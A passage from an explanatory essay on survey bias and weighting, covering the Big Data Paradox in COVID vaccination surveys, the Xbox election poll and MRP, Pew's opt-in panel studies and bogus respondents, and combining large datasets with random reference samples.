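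Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated perfect random samples of the nation to see how well they would have ranked the states. The samples varied in size and were divided among the states by population, with each state's estimate centred on the CDC's figure. A sample of 20 people could not include every state, and it took nearly 4,000 to match the survey's ranking on 27 March. Even 20,000 would barely have reached a correlation of 0.5 that week, because most adults were not yet eligible and the states' rates all lay between about 20 and 40 percent. The survey did much better by this measure in other weeks. A random sample would have needed more than 70,000 people to rank the states as well early in the campaign, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

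This is a good answer to the claim about 20 people, but 4,000 is not a demanding standard, because a typical state would have fewer than 80 people in such a sample and a standard error of five or six points. The Facebook survey had thousands of responses in a typical state, so its ranking errors came mainly from differences in bias between states, which were also very roughly five or six points. The average overestimate across states was about 15 points, so most of the bias was common to all the states and did not affect the ranking.

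The surveys still ranked some states very differently from the CDC. Both large surveys ranked Massachusetts 48th for uptake, while the CDC ranked it 7th. The two surveys also agreed with each other (0.49) more than either agreed with the CDC. They may have shared a selection bias, but the CDC's state figures may also have been wrong, since they lacked the corrections the CDC later made to its national series.

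### How the correlation can rise when nobody changes their behaviour

The data defect correlation of the Facebook survey rose during the spring. Reinhart and Tibshirani showed that this correlation can rise even if every person's chance of responding stays the same, so the rise does not necessarily mean that data quality declined.

Their model has two groups of equal size, which we can call willing and reluctant. Reluctant people are half as likely to have had a dose and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. Willing people are therefore half of the population but 80 percent of the respondents. If a share v of the willing group has had a dose, then

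true rate = 0.5v + 0.5(v/2) = 0.75v

survey estimate = 0.8v + 0.2(v/2) = 0.9v

The estimate is always 20 percent too high in relative terms, so the error in points grows as more people get vaccinated. With their figures of 30,000 responses from 250 million adults, the model gives:

| True rate | Survey estimate | Error (points) | Data defect correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
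| 15% | 18% | 3 | 0.0009 | 142 |
| 37.5% | 45% | 7.5 | 0.0017 | 42 |
| 60% | 72% | 12 | 0.0027 | 17 |

The correlation triples and the effective sample size falls by almost 90%, although the survey is no worse at recruiting people. The correlation depends on how much vaccination varies in the population as well as on who responds, so comparing it between dates, places or questions is a poor way to judge which survey has the better method.

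The real data resembled the model at first. When Reinhart and Tibshirani plotted the survey's estimates against the CDC's figures, each state followed a roughly straight line with its own slope for the first several months, but the lines flattened in April and May.

### When respondents give wrong answers

Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation from the total error, which includes any false answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani used two invented surveys to show what can go wrong when half the population is vaccinated. In one, an intimidating interviewer visits a perfect random sample, and everybody claims to be vaccinated. There is no selection bias, but the error is 50 percentage points and the calculated correlation is large. In the other, only vaccinated people take part, and half of them misread the question and say they are unvaccinated. The estimate of 50 percent is correct, so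 the calculated correlation is zero despite the severe selection bias.

Differences in wording may have affected the surveys' accuracy. The two large surveys asked directly whether the respondent had had a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked, "Do you personally know anyone who has already received the COVID-19 vaccine?" and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. People who are embarrassed to be unvaccinated may find it easier to admit this if they can say that they know someone who has had the vaccine. If so, the small Axios–Ipsos panel would be more accurate for a reason unrelated to sampling. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggested this only as a possibility, since nobody had tried both wordings on the same population. Bradley and colleagues thought the Axios–Ipsos wording might create pressures of its own.

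False answers are unlikely to explain the whole error. In the April figures, 43 percent of adults were unvaccinated and the survey overestimated vaccination by 16 points. If the sample was otherwise representative, more than a third of unvaccinated respondents must have falsely claimed to have had a dose. The shortage of less educated respondents is also direct evidence of selection. Both may well have contributed, and the CDC's count is not enough to separate their effects.

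### What the authors answered

*Nature* accepted the paper at the end of October 2021, and Reinhart was one of the referees. The published version gives rank correlations for both March and May. By May they had risen to 0.78 for the Facebook survey and 0.74 for the Household Pulse, so both surveys put nearly nine in ten pairs of states in the right order. Their estimates of the states' actual rates were no better than in March. The article acknowledges that the Delphi Group intended its survey for comparisons, but points out that the group had published estimates of national uptake anyway.

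The two sides disagreed less about the correlation than the tone of their exchange suggests. The preprint had already said that the correlation can rise while response behaviour stays fixed, and that it loses its simple meaning when there is measurement error. The published version keeps both concessions and adds that the effective sample size is still valid, because it comes directly from the total error. This is right, since σ²/error² contains no correlation. The survey with the intimidating interviewer has an effective sample size of 1, which describes its accuracy fairly but doesn't help anyone fix the survey.

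Bradley and colleagues conceded less about the survey's other uses. They noted that both large surveys had exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. They also argued that researchers cannot presume a survey is sound on other questions when it is known to be unrepresentative on one, so they need separate evidence for their own question. Bias on one question makes some bias unavoidable on closely related ones. Every adult has had a dose, is willing to have one or is hesitant, so the three shares add up to 100 percent. If the share who have had a dose is 17 points too high, the other two must together be 17 points too low.

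After publication, the authors extended the comparison to December 2021. The estimates from both large surveys levelled off in late July, while the CDC's count kept rising and caught up with them in late November. Anyone relying on the surveys for the trend would have concluded that people had stopped getting first doses.

The two-group model can produce this result too, again with no change in who responds. Once everyone in the willing group has had a dose, all further growth comes from the reluctant group, which is half of the population but only a fifth of the respondents. A 10-point rise in the population would then appear as a 4-point rise in the survey, so the same selection that exaggerated the trend in spring would understate it in autumn.

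### Which uses survive a large bias

If an estimate is the true value plus a bias, the difference between two estimates is the true difference plus the difference between the biases. If both estimates have the same bias, it cancels out, however large it is. The accuracy of the comparison therefore depends on how nearly constant the bias was in practice.

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, calculated effective sample sizes for several quantities from the Facebook survey and its Indian counterpart, which collected about 25,000 responses a week. For a change between two weeks, the effective size is the number of people that a random sample would need in each week. These are the medians over the study period:

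| Quantity | US | India |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination rate | 15 | 2 |
| Change from one week to the next | 10,113 | 1,922 |
| Relative change from one week to the next | 18,012 | 2,929 |
| Gap between women and men | 1,999 | not calculated |

The improvement is very large, but partly because weekly changes are hard to measure with random samples. Two random samples of 10,000 people each would measure the change with a standard error of about 0.7 points. The survey's median error for the weekly change was also 0.7 points, a fifth of the true rise of about 3.5 points a week. The errors were mostly in the same direction, so they accumulated. Between early February and mid-May, the CDC's figure rose by 46 points, from 15.6 to 61.9 percent, while the survey's rose by 56 points, from 20.7 to 76.9 percent. The formula that gives an effective sample size of 10,113 for a typical weekly change gives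 only about 38 for the change over the whole period.

A proportional bias would produce this pattern. If every estimate is 20 percent too high, every change in percentage points is also 20 percent too high, but relative changes are correct. Such a bias may help explain why relative weekly changes did best in the table.

The survey also captured when the pace of vaccination changed. In the 2023 preprint of the study, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues looked for these changes separately in the survey and CDC series. They found four periods in each, and the survey's periods overlapped with the CDC's.

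Comparisons between groups depend on whether the groups have similar biases. The Facebook survey correctly found that women were more likely than men to have had a dose, but its median gap was 5 points, compared with 7 in the CDC's data. Yang and colleagues also reported that adjusting the survey with the CDC's uptake data raised its effective sample size for vaccine hesitancy from 13 to 7,896. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model, fitted to the Axios–Ipsos panel, supplied both the adjustment and the benchmark for hesitancy.

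The Indian results also show that a small random sample can be inaccurate. A telephone survey of about 2,700 randomly chosen people a week overestimated vaccination by 14 points on average, even though 55 percent of the people it contacted took part. It was much more accurate than the Facebook survey, which overestimated vaccination by 37 points, but its median effective sample size was only 9.

As with election polls, a correction from one period may fail in the next. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the rate, while most later ones overestimated it.

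Officials could use the Facebook survey to see whether the pace of vaccination had picked up in a given week and, by May, which states were far behind. They could not use it to determine whether a state had passed 70 percent or how far vaccination had risen since the winter. Even the first two uses depend on the survey's bias changing slowly and differing little between places, which researchers need to check. One group that used the survey to study in-person schooling first compared the survey's figures with two datasets collected from school districts.

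The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge. A judge that overstates every model's win rate by 10 points still compares the models correctly. But if it overrates long answers and one model writes longer answers than another, its bias differs between them and the comparison can be wrong. Checking whether the bias differs requires human labels on answers from both models.

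## The Xbox poll and Pew's opt-in panels: what weighting can repair

Pollsters usually weight their data before publishing averages, so that groups with too few respondents count for more. How much this helps varies. In 2012, researchers polled players on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform, 93 percent of them men, and their adjusted estimate came within a percentage point of the presidential election result. In 2016, the Pew Research Center surveyed members of three commercial opt-in panels, tried a range of weighting methods, and could remove only about 30 percent of the bias.

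### Calibration weighting

Each person k in a sample starts with a weight d_k. In a probability sample, this is one divided by the person's chance of selection, so someone with a chance of 1 in 1,000 stands for 1,000 people. Nobody knows the chances in a volunteer sample, so everyone usually starts with the same weight. Suppose a census also gives the population totals for some characteristics, such as the number of graduates. The starting weights will rarely reproduce those totals. Deville and Särndal (1992) proposed choosing new weights w_k that reproduce them exactly and otherwise stay as close as possible to the starting weights:

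minimise Σ D(w_k, d_k) subject to Σ w_k z_k = T

The sums run over the sample. Here z_k lists person k's characteristics (for example, 1 for a graduate and 0 for anyone else), T lists the population totals, and D is a distance measure the analyst chooses. Different choices of D lead to methods that survey statisticians had previously treated as separate.

One choice is the squared distance, D = (w_k − d_k)²/(2d_k). Setting the derivatives to zero gives w_k = d_k(1 + λ·z_k), where λ has one number for each characteristic, set so that the totals match. If X_k is person k's answer, the weighted total of the answers becomes

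Σ w_k X_k = Σ d_k X_k + B·(T − Σ d_k z_k)

where B holds the slopes from a weighted regression of X on z within the sample. This is the *regression estimator*. If the sample has too many graduates and graduates are more supportive, it lowers the estimate by the excess of graduates times the slope. The characteristic z can also be an AI label, since the AI has labelled every item and the total is known. Fixing B at 1 then gives the difference estimator.

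Another choice, D = w_k log(w_k/d_k) − w_k + d_k, gives w_k = d_k × exp(λ·z_k). If the characteristics are categories, this multiplies a person's starting weight by one factor for each category they belong to, so a woman with a degree gets the factor for women times the factor for graduates. This is called *raking*. In practice, a computer adjusts the weights to match the correct proportions for sex, then for education, which slightly disturbs the sex proportions, and repeats the cycle until both match. Raking needs only the separate totals for sex and education, not the number of women with degrees, and its weights are never negative. Yang and Kim trace this kind of weighting to Deming and Stephan, who in 1940 adjusted a sample from the US census to match the full census's demographic counts.

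The choice of distance doesn't matter when the characteristics divide the population into separate cells of known size. The weighting is then *poststratification*, which multiplies each respondent's starting weight by the true size of their cell divided by its estimated size.

### A sample with too many graduates

Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll about a new law. Graduates are 70 percent of the sample but 35 percent of the population.

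| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Support among respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 70% | 35% | 0.50 | 60% |
| Others | 30% | 65% | 2.17 | 40% |

The raw estimate is 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 40 = 54 percent. The weighted estimate is 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 40 = 47 percent. If the respondents in each group are typical of that group, 47 percent is the true figure, and weighting has removed a seven-point bias.

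The price is some precision. Each non-graduate now counts more than four times as much as a graduate, so the estimate depends heavily on 300 people. The usual measure of the loss is the variance-based effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (700 × 0.50² + 300 × 2.17²) ≈ 632

The standard error rises from 1.6 points to about 2.0, which is a small price for removing seven points of bias.

Now suppose that people who like the law are more willing to answer, so that respondents in each group are 5 points more supportive than the group as a whole. True support is 55 percent among graduates, 35 percent among others and 42 percent overall. The sample and the weights are the same as before, so the weighted estimate is still 47 percent, which is 5 points too high. Further weighting by education cannot help, because both groups already have their correct shares. Adding more respondents cannot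 help either if they are the same kinds of people.

Nothing in the data distinguishes this case from the first one. The variance-based effective sample size is 632 in both, but the bias-adjusted effective sample size is about 85 in the second. Weighting by a set of characteristics removes selection bias completely only if, among people who share those characteristics, those who answered have the same average as those who didn't.

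### The weighted identity

Meng extended the identity for the error of a raw average to weighted averages:

error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ

As before, f is the fraction of the population in the data and σ is the standard deviation of the value of interest. ρ_w is the correlation across the population between that value and a person's weight, where everyone outside the data has a weight of zero. CV is the standard deviation of the respondents' weights divided by their mean. If all the weights are equal, CV is zero and the formula reduces to the unweighted one.

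Weighting can therefore bring the correlation closer to zero, but it also multiplies whatever correlation remains by a larger factor. In the graduate example, CV² is 0.583, so for a small f the factor grows to √1.583, or about 1.26, times its unweighted size. The weights therefore reduce the error only if they cut the correlation by more than a fifth. In the second version of the example, they reduced the error from 12 points to 5, which means the correlation fell by about two-thirds.

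The penalty is larger when the data cover most of the population. If a file with weights this variable covered 80 percent of people, the factor would almost double, and weighting would have to halve the correlation to help. At full coverage the plain average is already exact, so unequal weights can only add error.

If an analyst knew each person's chance of being in the data, weighting people in inverse proportion to those chances would make the correlation zero on average. For volunteers, the analyst has to estimate the chances, and badly underestimating one person's chance gives that person a huge weight. Statisticians limit the damage by trimming the largest weights. Meng doubts that estimated weights can bring the correlation down to about 1/√N, its level in a random sample, so weighted data are still subject to the law of large populations.

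Kawano and colleagues describe a second way to reduce the error, by modeling the answers. Like the Xbox researchers, an analyst uses people's characteristics to predict what they would say, then averages the predictions over the whole population. This works if whatever the model cannot predict about the answers is unrelated to who took part.

### 750,000 interviews with Xbox players

In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues describe a poll that was open on the Xbox platform for the last 45 days of the 2012 campaign between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. It collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people, who could answer once a day. Before answering for the first time, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 presidential vote.

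Men were 93 percent of the sample and 47 percent of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65 percent of the sample and 19 percent of the electorate. Obama won 52 percent of the vote for the two main candidates, but the raw answers pointed to a landslide for Romney.

Combining all eight characteristics gives 176,256 cells. Simple poststratification would take the average answer in each cell and weight it by the cell's size, but a typical four-day stretch of the poll had only about 67,000 interviews, so most cells were empty. The researchers used *multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP) instead. First they fitted a regression model to predict the answer in every cell:

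log-odds of supporting Obama = b₀ + b₁ × (Obama's 2008 share in the state) + effects for state, education, sex, age, race, party, ideology and past vote

(This model covers people who backed one of the two main candidates. A similar one predicted whether they did.)

The model estimates an effect for each characteristic rather than for each cell. Its prediction for a Democratic woman over 65 who has a degree and lives in Wyoming adds up the effects for Democrats, women, over-65s, graduates and Wyoming, and many other respondents help to estimate each of these. The "multilevel" part of the model stabilises the estimates for rare categories. It assumes that the effects for, say, the 51 states come from a normal distribution whose spread it estimates from the data. This pulls each state's effect towards the average, strongly if the state has only a handful of respondents and barely if it has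 thousands.

The second step was ordinary poststratification. If N_j is the number of voters in cell j and p_j is the predicted support there, the national estimate is ΣN_j p_j / ΣN_j. To estimate support in a state or group, the sums include only its cells. The cell sizes came from the 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. The researchers avoided the 2012 exit polls because a forecaster could not have had them before the election.

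On the day before the election, the adjusted national estimate was 0.6 points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington DC, the average error was 2.5 points and the median 1.8. For single groups, such as women or graduates, the median gap from the 2012 exit poll was 1.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, few of whom probably played Xbox, Obama's estimated support was 49.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in the exit poll.

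The errors were less random than they appear from these figures. Wang and colleagues list the 30 largest groups defined by two characteristics. Obama's support was too high in 20 of them and too low in six, and among white moderates it was 7 points too high. It was also about 3 points too high among both white men and white women. Since they made up most of the electorate, other errors must have cancelled part of this in the national figure. The exit poll has errors too, which may explain some of the gaps. Wang and colleagues also studied only one election and published their analysis after the result was known. The 0.6-point result is good but partly due to luck, and the state errors are probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

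### What party and past vote added

The large sample helped because it included thousands of women, even though they made up only 7 percent of it. But the choice of variables mattered more, as the reaction to the first presidential debate shows.

After the debate on 3 October, published polls swung sharply to Romney. Pew's polls had Obama ahead by 51 to 42 percent among registered voters in mid-September and tied with Romney at 46 in early October. The share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47 to 42 percent, while the share who remembered voting for John McCain rose from 32 to 37. Either the debate had changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, or a different mix of people was answering the polls.

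Pew's samples were separate, so its data couldn't show which explanation was right. The Xbox data could, because respondents had stated their party and past vote when they joined. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) first adjusted the Xbox data for demographics alone and found much the same swing as in the published polls. When they added party, ideology and past vote, most of the swing disappeared. Democrats had become less willing to answer, even compared with Republicans of the same age, sex, race, education and state. Among respondents who took part both before and after the debate, only an estimated 0.5 percent moved from Obama to Romney, and 0.2 percent moved the other way.

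That last estimate comes from a later chapter by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, which also reports results from plain raking on the Xbox data. After raking on party and past vote as well as demographics, the estimates no longer showed a Romney landslide, although they seemed to overstate Obama's support throughout. So a simple method with the right variables corrected most of the error, and the more elaborate model improved on it.

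### Pew's comparison of weighting methods

A poll about voting is a favourable case for weighting, since past vote and party predict the answer so well. Pew's test covered a much wider range of questions. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) used more than 30,000 interviews from June and July 2016, over 10,000 from each of three panel companies. The questionnaire included 24 items, such as smoking, home ownership, health insurance and voting in the last two national elections, that could be compared with benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys.

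Pew compared raking with two other methods. *Matching*, which the 2024 election survey also used, takes 1,500 people from a file that represents the population, pairs each with the most similar respondent, and discards the remaining respondents. *Propensity weighting* estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the panel data rather than the population file, and gives larger weights to the less likely kinds. Pew also tried four combinations of the three methods.

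The researchers ran each method with only demographics (age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region), then again with four political variables added (party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian). No single government survey records all of these, so they built the population file from a large census survey and filled in the missing political variables with a statistical model. They repeated everything 1,000 times on random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 respondents.

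Before weighting, the average absolute bias was 8.4 points. With 8,000 respondents, the three basic methods reduced it to:

| Method | Demographics only | Demographics and political variables |
|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The best result, 6.0 points, is a reduction of just under 30 percent. Adding the political variables improved the average by about 1.4 points, whereas replacing raking with a more complex method never improved it by more than 0.3 points. With 2,000 respondents, matching on its own did one point worse than raking, because there were too few people to choose from.

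Extra respondents made almost no difference to the bias, so the big data paradox persisted after weighting. When Mercer and colleagues raked on both sets of variables, the average margin of error fell from 1.8 points with 2,000 respondents to 0.5 with 8,000, but the average bias stayed at 6.3.

Both the bias and the benefit of weighting varied widely by topic. Questions about political engagement had the worst raw bias, 22.3 points. Demographic weighting reduced it by only 2.9 points, but the political variables removed another 8.8. Unsurprisingly, voter registration, one of those variables, helps to correct estimates of voting. Even so, the best combination of methods overstated 2012 turnout by 8 points, compared with 23 in the raw data. Neither set of variables helped much with questions about family and personal characteristics.

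On personal finances, weighting made the bias worse. The panels had too many people with postgraduate degrees but also too many on low incomes, and 13 points too many from households that had received food stamps. Weighting down the graduates corrected the education figures but also reduced the influence of some better-off respondents, so the sample became even poorer. Registered voters tend to be better off too, so weighting them down had the same effect. In terms of Meng's identity, the weights increased the correlation they were meant to reduce. The researchers suggest weighting on a more direct measure of people's economic situation.

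Adding political variables to the raking lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act from 51 to 46 percent. This was closer to other polls, but there was no true value to check it against. Weighting on political variables also requires accurate population figures. Mercer and colleagues warn that the public's party loyalties change, so out-of-date figures could hide a real change in opinion. The Xbox poll was less exposed to this problem because it asked each person's party only once and then tracked changes in vote intention.

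Pew did not test MRP, which needs a separate model for each question, making it inconvenient for a long questionnaire. MRP might have done better on some of the 24 items. But if demographics and party do not capture why panel members are poorer than other people, a better model of the same variables will not remove that bias.

### Answers that weighting cannot correct

Some of the gap between a survey and its benchmark, treated so far as selection bias, is measurement error. Mercer and colleagues thought part of the remaining error in turnout came from people who falsely claimed to have voted. Later work at Pew found a more general problem.

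Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They counted a respondent as bogus for taking the survey several times, reporting living outside the United States, repeatedly giving written answers that did not fit the question, or approving of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4 to 7 percent of the interviews from opt-in sources and 1 percent of those from two panels recruited from random samples of home addresses.

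These people tended to give positive answers rather than random ones, which would mostly have added noise. About 78 percent approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and 84 percent approved of Obama's health care law. Some seemed to think they were doing market research and wrote things like "Great product" whatever the question was. Common checks caught few of them. 84 percent passed a question meant to catch inattentive people, and 87 percent passed a check for answering too fast.

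How much bogus respondents distort an average depends on the question. Suppose 6 percent of respondents are bogus and 80 percent of them approve of a president, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. The poll's estimate will be 0.94 × 40 + 0.06 × 80 = 42.4 percent, which is 2.4 points too high. Kennedy and colleagues found errors of about this size. But if a question asks about something that is true of 1 percent of people, and half the bogus respondents say yes, the estimate will be about 4 percent, four times the true figure.

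This can produce alarming headlines. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov in which one in five young Americans seemed to think the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a probability-based sample the question, 3 percent of young adults agreed, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*.

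Weighting changes how much each answer counts but doesn't correct false answers. It can even increase the error if bogus respondents claim to belong to an underrepresented group. In the 2020 study, 30 percent of the bogus cases said they were Hispanic, compared with 10 percent of all respondents. One reason is that the survey asked this as a yes-or-no question, and people who answer at random say yes half the time. If weighting doubles the weight of respondents who said they were Hispanic, it also doubles the weight of the false answers among them.

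In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) compared 2021 data from three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, each with about 5,000 people. The Pew Research Center weighted every sample on 12 variables, including volunteering, religion and how often people used the internet. After this thorough weighting, the average absolute error on 28 benchmarks was still 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples, compared with 2.6 for the probability-based panels.

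Much of the difference seems to come from false answers:

| Group | Opt-in: yes to at least 10 of 16 questions | Opt-in: average error (points) | Probability-based: average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 15% | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Hispanic | 19% | 10.8 | 3.6 |

In the probability-based panels, only 1 to 2 percent of either group said yes that often. Similarly large shares of the opt-in respondents said they received at least three of four government benefits, including Social Security and unemployment pay, though hardly anyone receives that many. The opt-in samples also overstated food-stamp use by 16 percentage points. This casts some doubt on the 2018 study's account of personal finances, in which an excess of food-stamp households suggested that the panels attracted poorer people, because some of those respondents may not have been poor or may not have been reading the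 questions.

The checks miss most bogus respondents, and Sen and Lahiri (2024) warn in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* that deleting the ones caught may make matters worse. They propose using a probability survey that asked the same questions to estimate the bias, then subtracting it. Unlike weighting alone, this correction requires good answers from a second source.

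Random recruitment seems to help partly because people cannot sign themselves up. It helped even though few of the people invited took part. Sen and Lahiri put the response rates of the three probability-based panels at 3 to 7 percent, counting refusals to join the panels. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that probability sampling is no longer an informative sign of accuracy, though they work for a firm that sells both kinds of survey. Pew's data support them on turnout in 2020, which all three probability-based panels overstated by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples were within 3 points. Across all the benchmarks, however, random recruitment halved the error.

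### Why the adjustment worked better for the Xbox poll

The Xbox sample looked far less like the population than Pew's opt-in panels did, so a sample's visible imbalance is a poor guide to how well weighting will work. That depends on how much selection bias can remain among people with the same recorded characteristics.

Suppose a candidate's supporters are 1.2 times as likely to answer a poll as other people in the same cell. If half the cell supports the candidate, 54.5 percent of respondents will, an error of 4.5 points. If 95 percent of the cell does, 95.8 percent of respondents will, an error of only 0.8 points. When the researchers divided voters by party, ideology and past vote, many of the cells must have been nearly unanimous. Demographic cells are much more mixed, which is why matching left such a large error in the 2024 election survey's estimate of Trump's share.

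Pew had no equally good predictors for most of its 24 questions. Age, education and party poorly predict whether someone receives food stamps, so people in the same cell differ widely, and those who join panels can be quite unlike those who don't. Where Pew did have a closely related variable, as with registration and voting, weighting removed about half the bias.

How much careless respondents distort a result also depends on the question. Choosing between Obama and Romney offers no obvious "yes" for them to pick, and Kennedy and colleagues found that bogus cases had little effect on figures for party affiliation. Careless answers distort results much more when the question is about benefits or an unusual belief.

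Developers who collect human labels can use weighting in the same limited way. If labellers skip many coding questions, developers can give the labelled ones more weight so that the mix of topics matches the full pool. This does not help if labellers skip the hardest coding questions and the AI judge makes most of its mistakes on those. Weighting also does not correct any wrong AI labels.

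## Joining a large dataset to a small random sample: farm records and opt-in surveys

Weighting on a handful of population totals left most of the bias in Pew's opt-in panels. A probability sample can supply much more than a few totals. Statisticians call it a *reference sample* when they use it to correct a large nonprobability dataset. How much it can correct depends mainly on whether it includes the outcome, the quantity they want to estimate. If it does, and they can tell which of its members are also in the large dataset, they don't need to know why anyone is missing from that dataset. If it includes only background characteristics, they have to assume that those characteristics account for who is in the large dataset.

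### Counting the covered farms and sampling the rest

Suppose an agency wants the average size of a country's farms. It has records for 85 percent of them, with an average of 50 hectares. It also surveys 1,000 farms at random and looks each one up in the file. It finds 850 of them there, and the other 150 average 40 hectares. The combined estimate is

0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 40 = 48.5 hectares

Kim and Tam (2020) proposed this estimator in *Data integration by combining big data and survey sample data*. It counts the covered part of the population in full and uses the random sample only for the uncovered part. It works even if farms are missing from the file for reasons related to their size, or for any other reason, because the 150 are a random sample of all the farms outside it.

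The gain in precision is large. Suppose farm sizes have a standard deviation of 20 hectares in both parts. The average of 150 farms then has a standard error of 20/√150, or 1.63 hectares, but it makes up only 15 percent of the estimate, so the final standard error is 0.245. A simple random sample would need (20/0.245)², or about 6,700 farms, to do as well. The general formula is

n_eff = n/(1−f) × S²/S_c²

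where f is the fraction of the population in the file, S² is the variance across all farms and S_c² is the variance among the uncovered ones. (The 10-hectare gap between the two parts makes S² slightly larger than S_c² here, so the exact answer is nearer 6,900.) If the missing farms included a few enormous estates, S_c² would be much larger than S² and the gain would be smaller.

If the true average is 48.5 hectares, the options compare like this:

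| Data used | Bias (hectares) | Standard error (hectares) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| File alone | 1.5 | 0 | about 180 farms |
| Random sample alone | 0 | 0.64 | 1,000 farms |
| Both | 0 | 0.24 | about 6,700 farms |

In a country with 100,000 farms, the agency would have to process 85,000 records to avoid surveying about 5,700 more farms, so using the file saves money only if processing a record costs less than a fifteenth as much as a survey response.

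The method assumes that everyone in the random sample responds, but farmers who never filed a record may well ignore a survey too. The resulting error is limited because the agency knows that exactly 15 percent of farms are outside the file. If the survey overstates the average size of those farms by 4 hectares, the final estimate is 0.6 hectares too high. But this error is more than twice the standard error, so a 95 percent interval would probably miss the true value.

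The agency also has to match the two sources correctly. Kim and Tam simulated a case with no unique identifiers, where a statistician had to guess from a few shared characteristics whether each sampled unit was in the file. Treating the guesses as correct gave a root mean squared error of 0.130, hardly better than the file alone (0.135) and far worse than the random sample alone (0.037). Correcting for wrong guesses reduced the error to 0.035, while perfect matching reduced it to 0.024, so nearly all the benefit of adding the file depended on knowing which sampled units were in it.

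### When the records are wrong

So far the file has had a selection problem but no measurement error. If farmers understate their land, counting their records in full carries the error straight into the estimate. The same random sample can correct this, because 850 of its farms have both a record and a measured size. Suppose the file's average is 47 hectares, and those 850 farms turn out to be 3 hectares larger on average than their records show. The estimate becomes

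0.85 × (47 + 3) + 0.15 × 40 = 48.5 hectares

The correction of 3 hectares is itself an estimate, so it adds uncertainty. If the gaps between measured and recorded size have a standard deviation of 5 hectares, the equivalent random sample falls from about 6,700 farms to 4,900. If the standard deviation is 20 hectares, the same as that of the farm sizes themselves, it falls to 1,000, and the file no longer improves the agency's estimate.

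Kim and Tam use a regression in place of the fixed gap, so that the correction can depend on the recorded value. They tested it on a simulated population of a million with a true average of about 3. The file covered half the population and recorded values that were about 1 too low on average. These were the root mean squared errors:

| Estimate | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| File alone | 1.101 |
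| Covered half counted as recorded, other half sampled | 0.495 |
| Random sample of 1,000 alone | 0.031 |
| Regression using both | 0.024 |

Correcting only the selection bias still left an estimate 16 times worse than one made without the file. When a file covers the whole population, there is no uncovered part to sample, so only the wrong values need correcting. A developer whose AI judge has labelled every item is in this position.

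### The Australian farm census

Kim and Tam applied their method to Australia's 2015–16 Agricultural Census, which had a response rate of 85 percent. Their random sample came from a government survey of farms the year before, so the measurement error was in the sample, whose figures were a year old. The census had current figures, but only for the farms that responded.

They fitted a line relating the old figures to the new ones, using the farms that appeared in both sources. They then used it to convert the survey's figures for every sampled farm, including those that had not answered the census. Finally, they adjusted the survey weights so that the sample reproduced the census totals for the farms that had answered the census.

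The results by state covered the total area of farms and the number of dairy cattle. The combined estimates had narrower intervals than the survey alone, though the year-old figures reduced the gain. Overall, the 90 percent intervals contained the official figures. The raw census totals were much too low, as is likely when a total leaves out 15 percent of farms.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics produced the official figures from the same census by filling in missing answers, so they are not an independent check. The conversion assumes that the old and new figures had the same relationship on farms that ignored the census as on farms that answered it. For example, a farmer who had just sold the herd might not have returned the form, and the method would then count cattle that were no longer there.

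### When the reference sample lacks the outcome

Reference samples rarely measure the exact outcome of interest unless an agency designs one to do so. More often, a large government survey records people's age, education and work, and only the volunteers in an opt-in survey answer the question of interest. The reference sample can then show how the volunteers differ from the population in these traits, but not how anyone else would have answered.

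Suppose 40 percent of a population of 100,000 adults are graduates. Among graduates, 60 percent belong to a club, compared with 30 percent of everyone else, so the true membership rate is 42 percent. An online survey gets answers from 3 percent of graduates and 1 percent of the others, which is 1,200 graduates and 600 others. Its raw estimate of the membership rate is 50 percent.

One remedy is *inverse-probability weighting*. A graduate had a 3 percent chance of taking part and so stands for about 33 people, while each of the others stands for 100. The weighted estimate is 42 percent. In practice the researchers have to estimate these chances from many characteristics at once. Write z for a person's characteristics and π(z) for the chance that someone with those characteristics is among the volunteers. If the researchers knew z for the whole population, they could fit an ordinary logistic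 regression by maximising

Σ_volunteers log[π(z)/(1−π(z))] + Σ_everyone log[1−π(z)]

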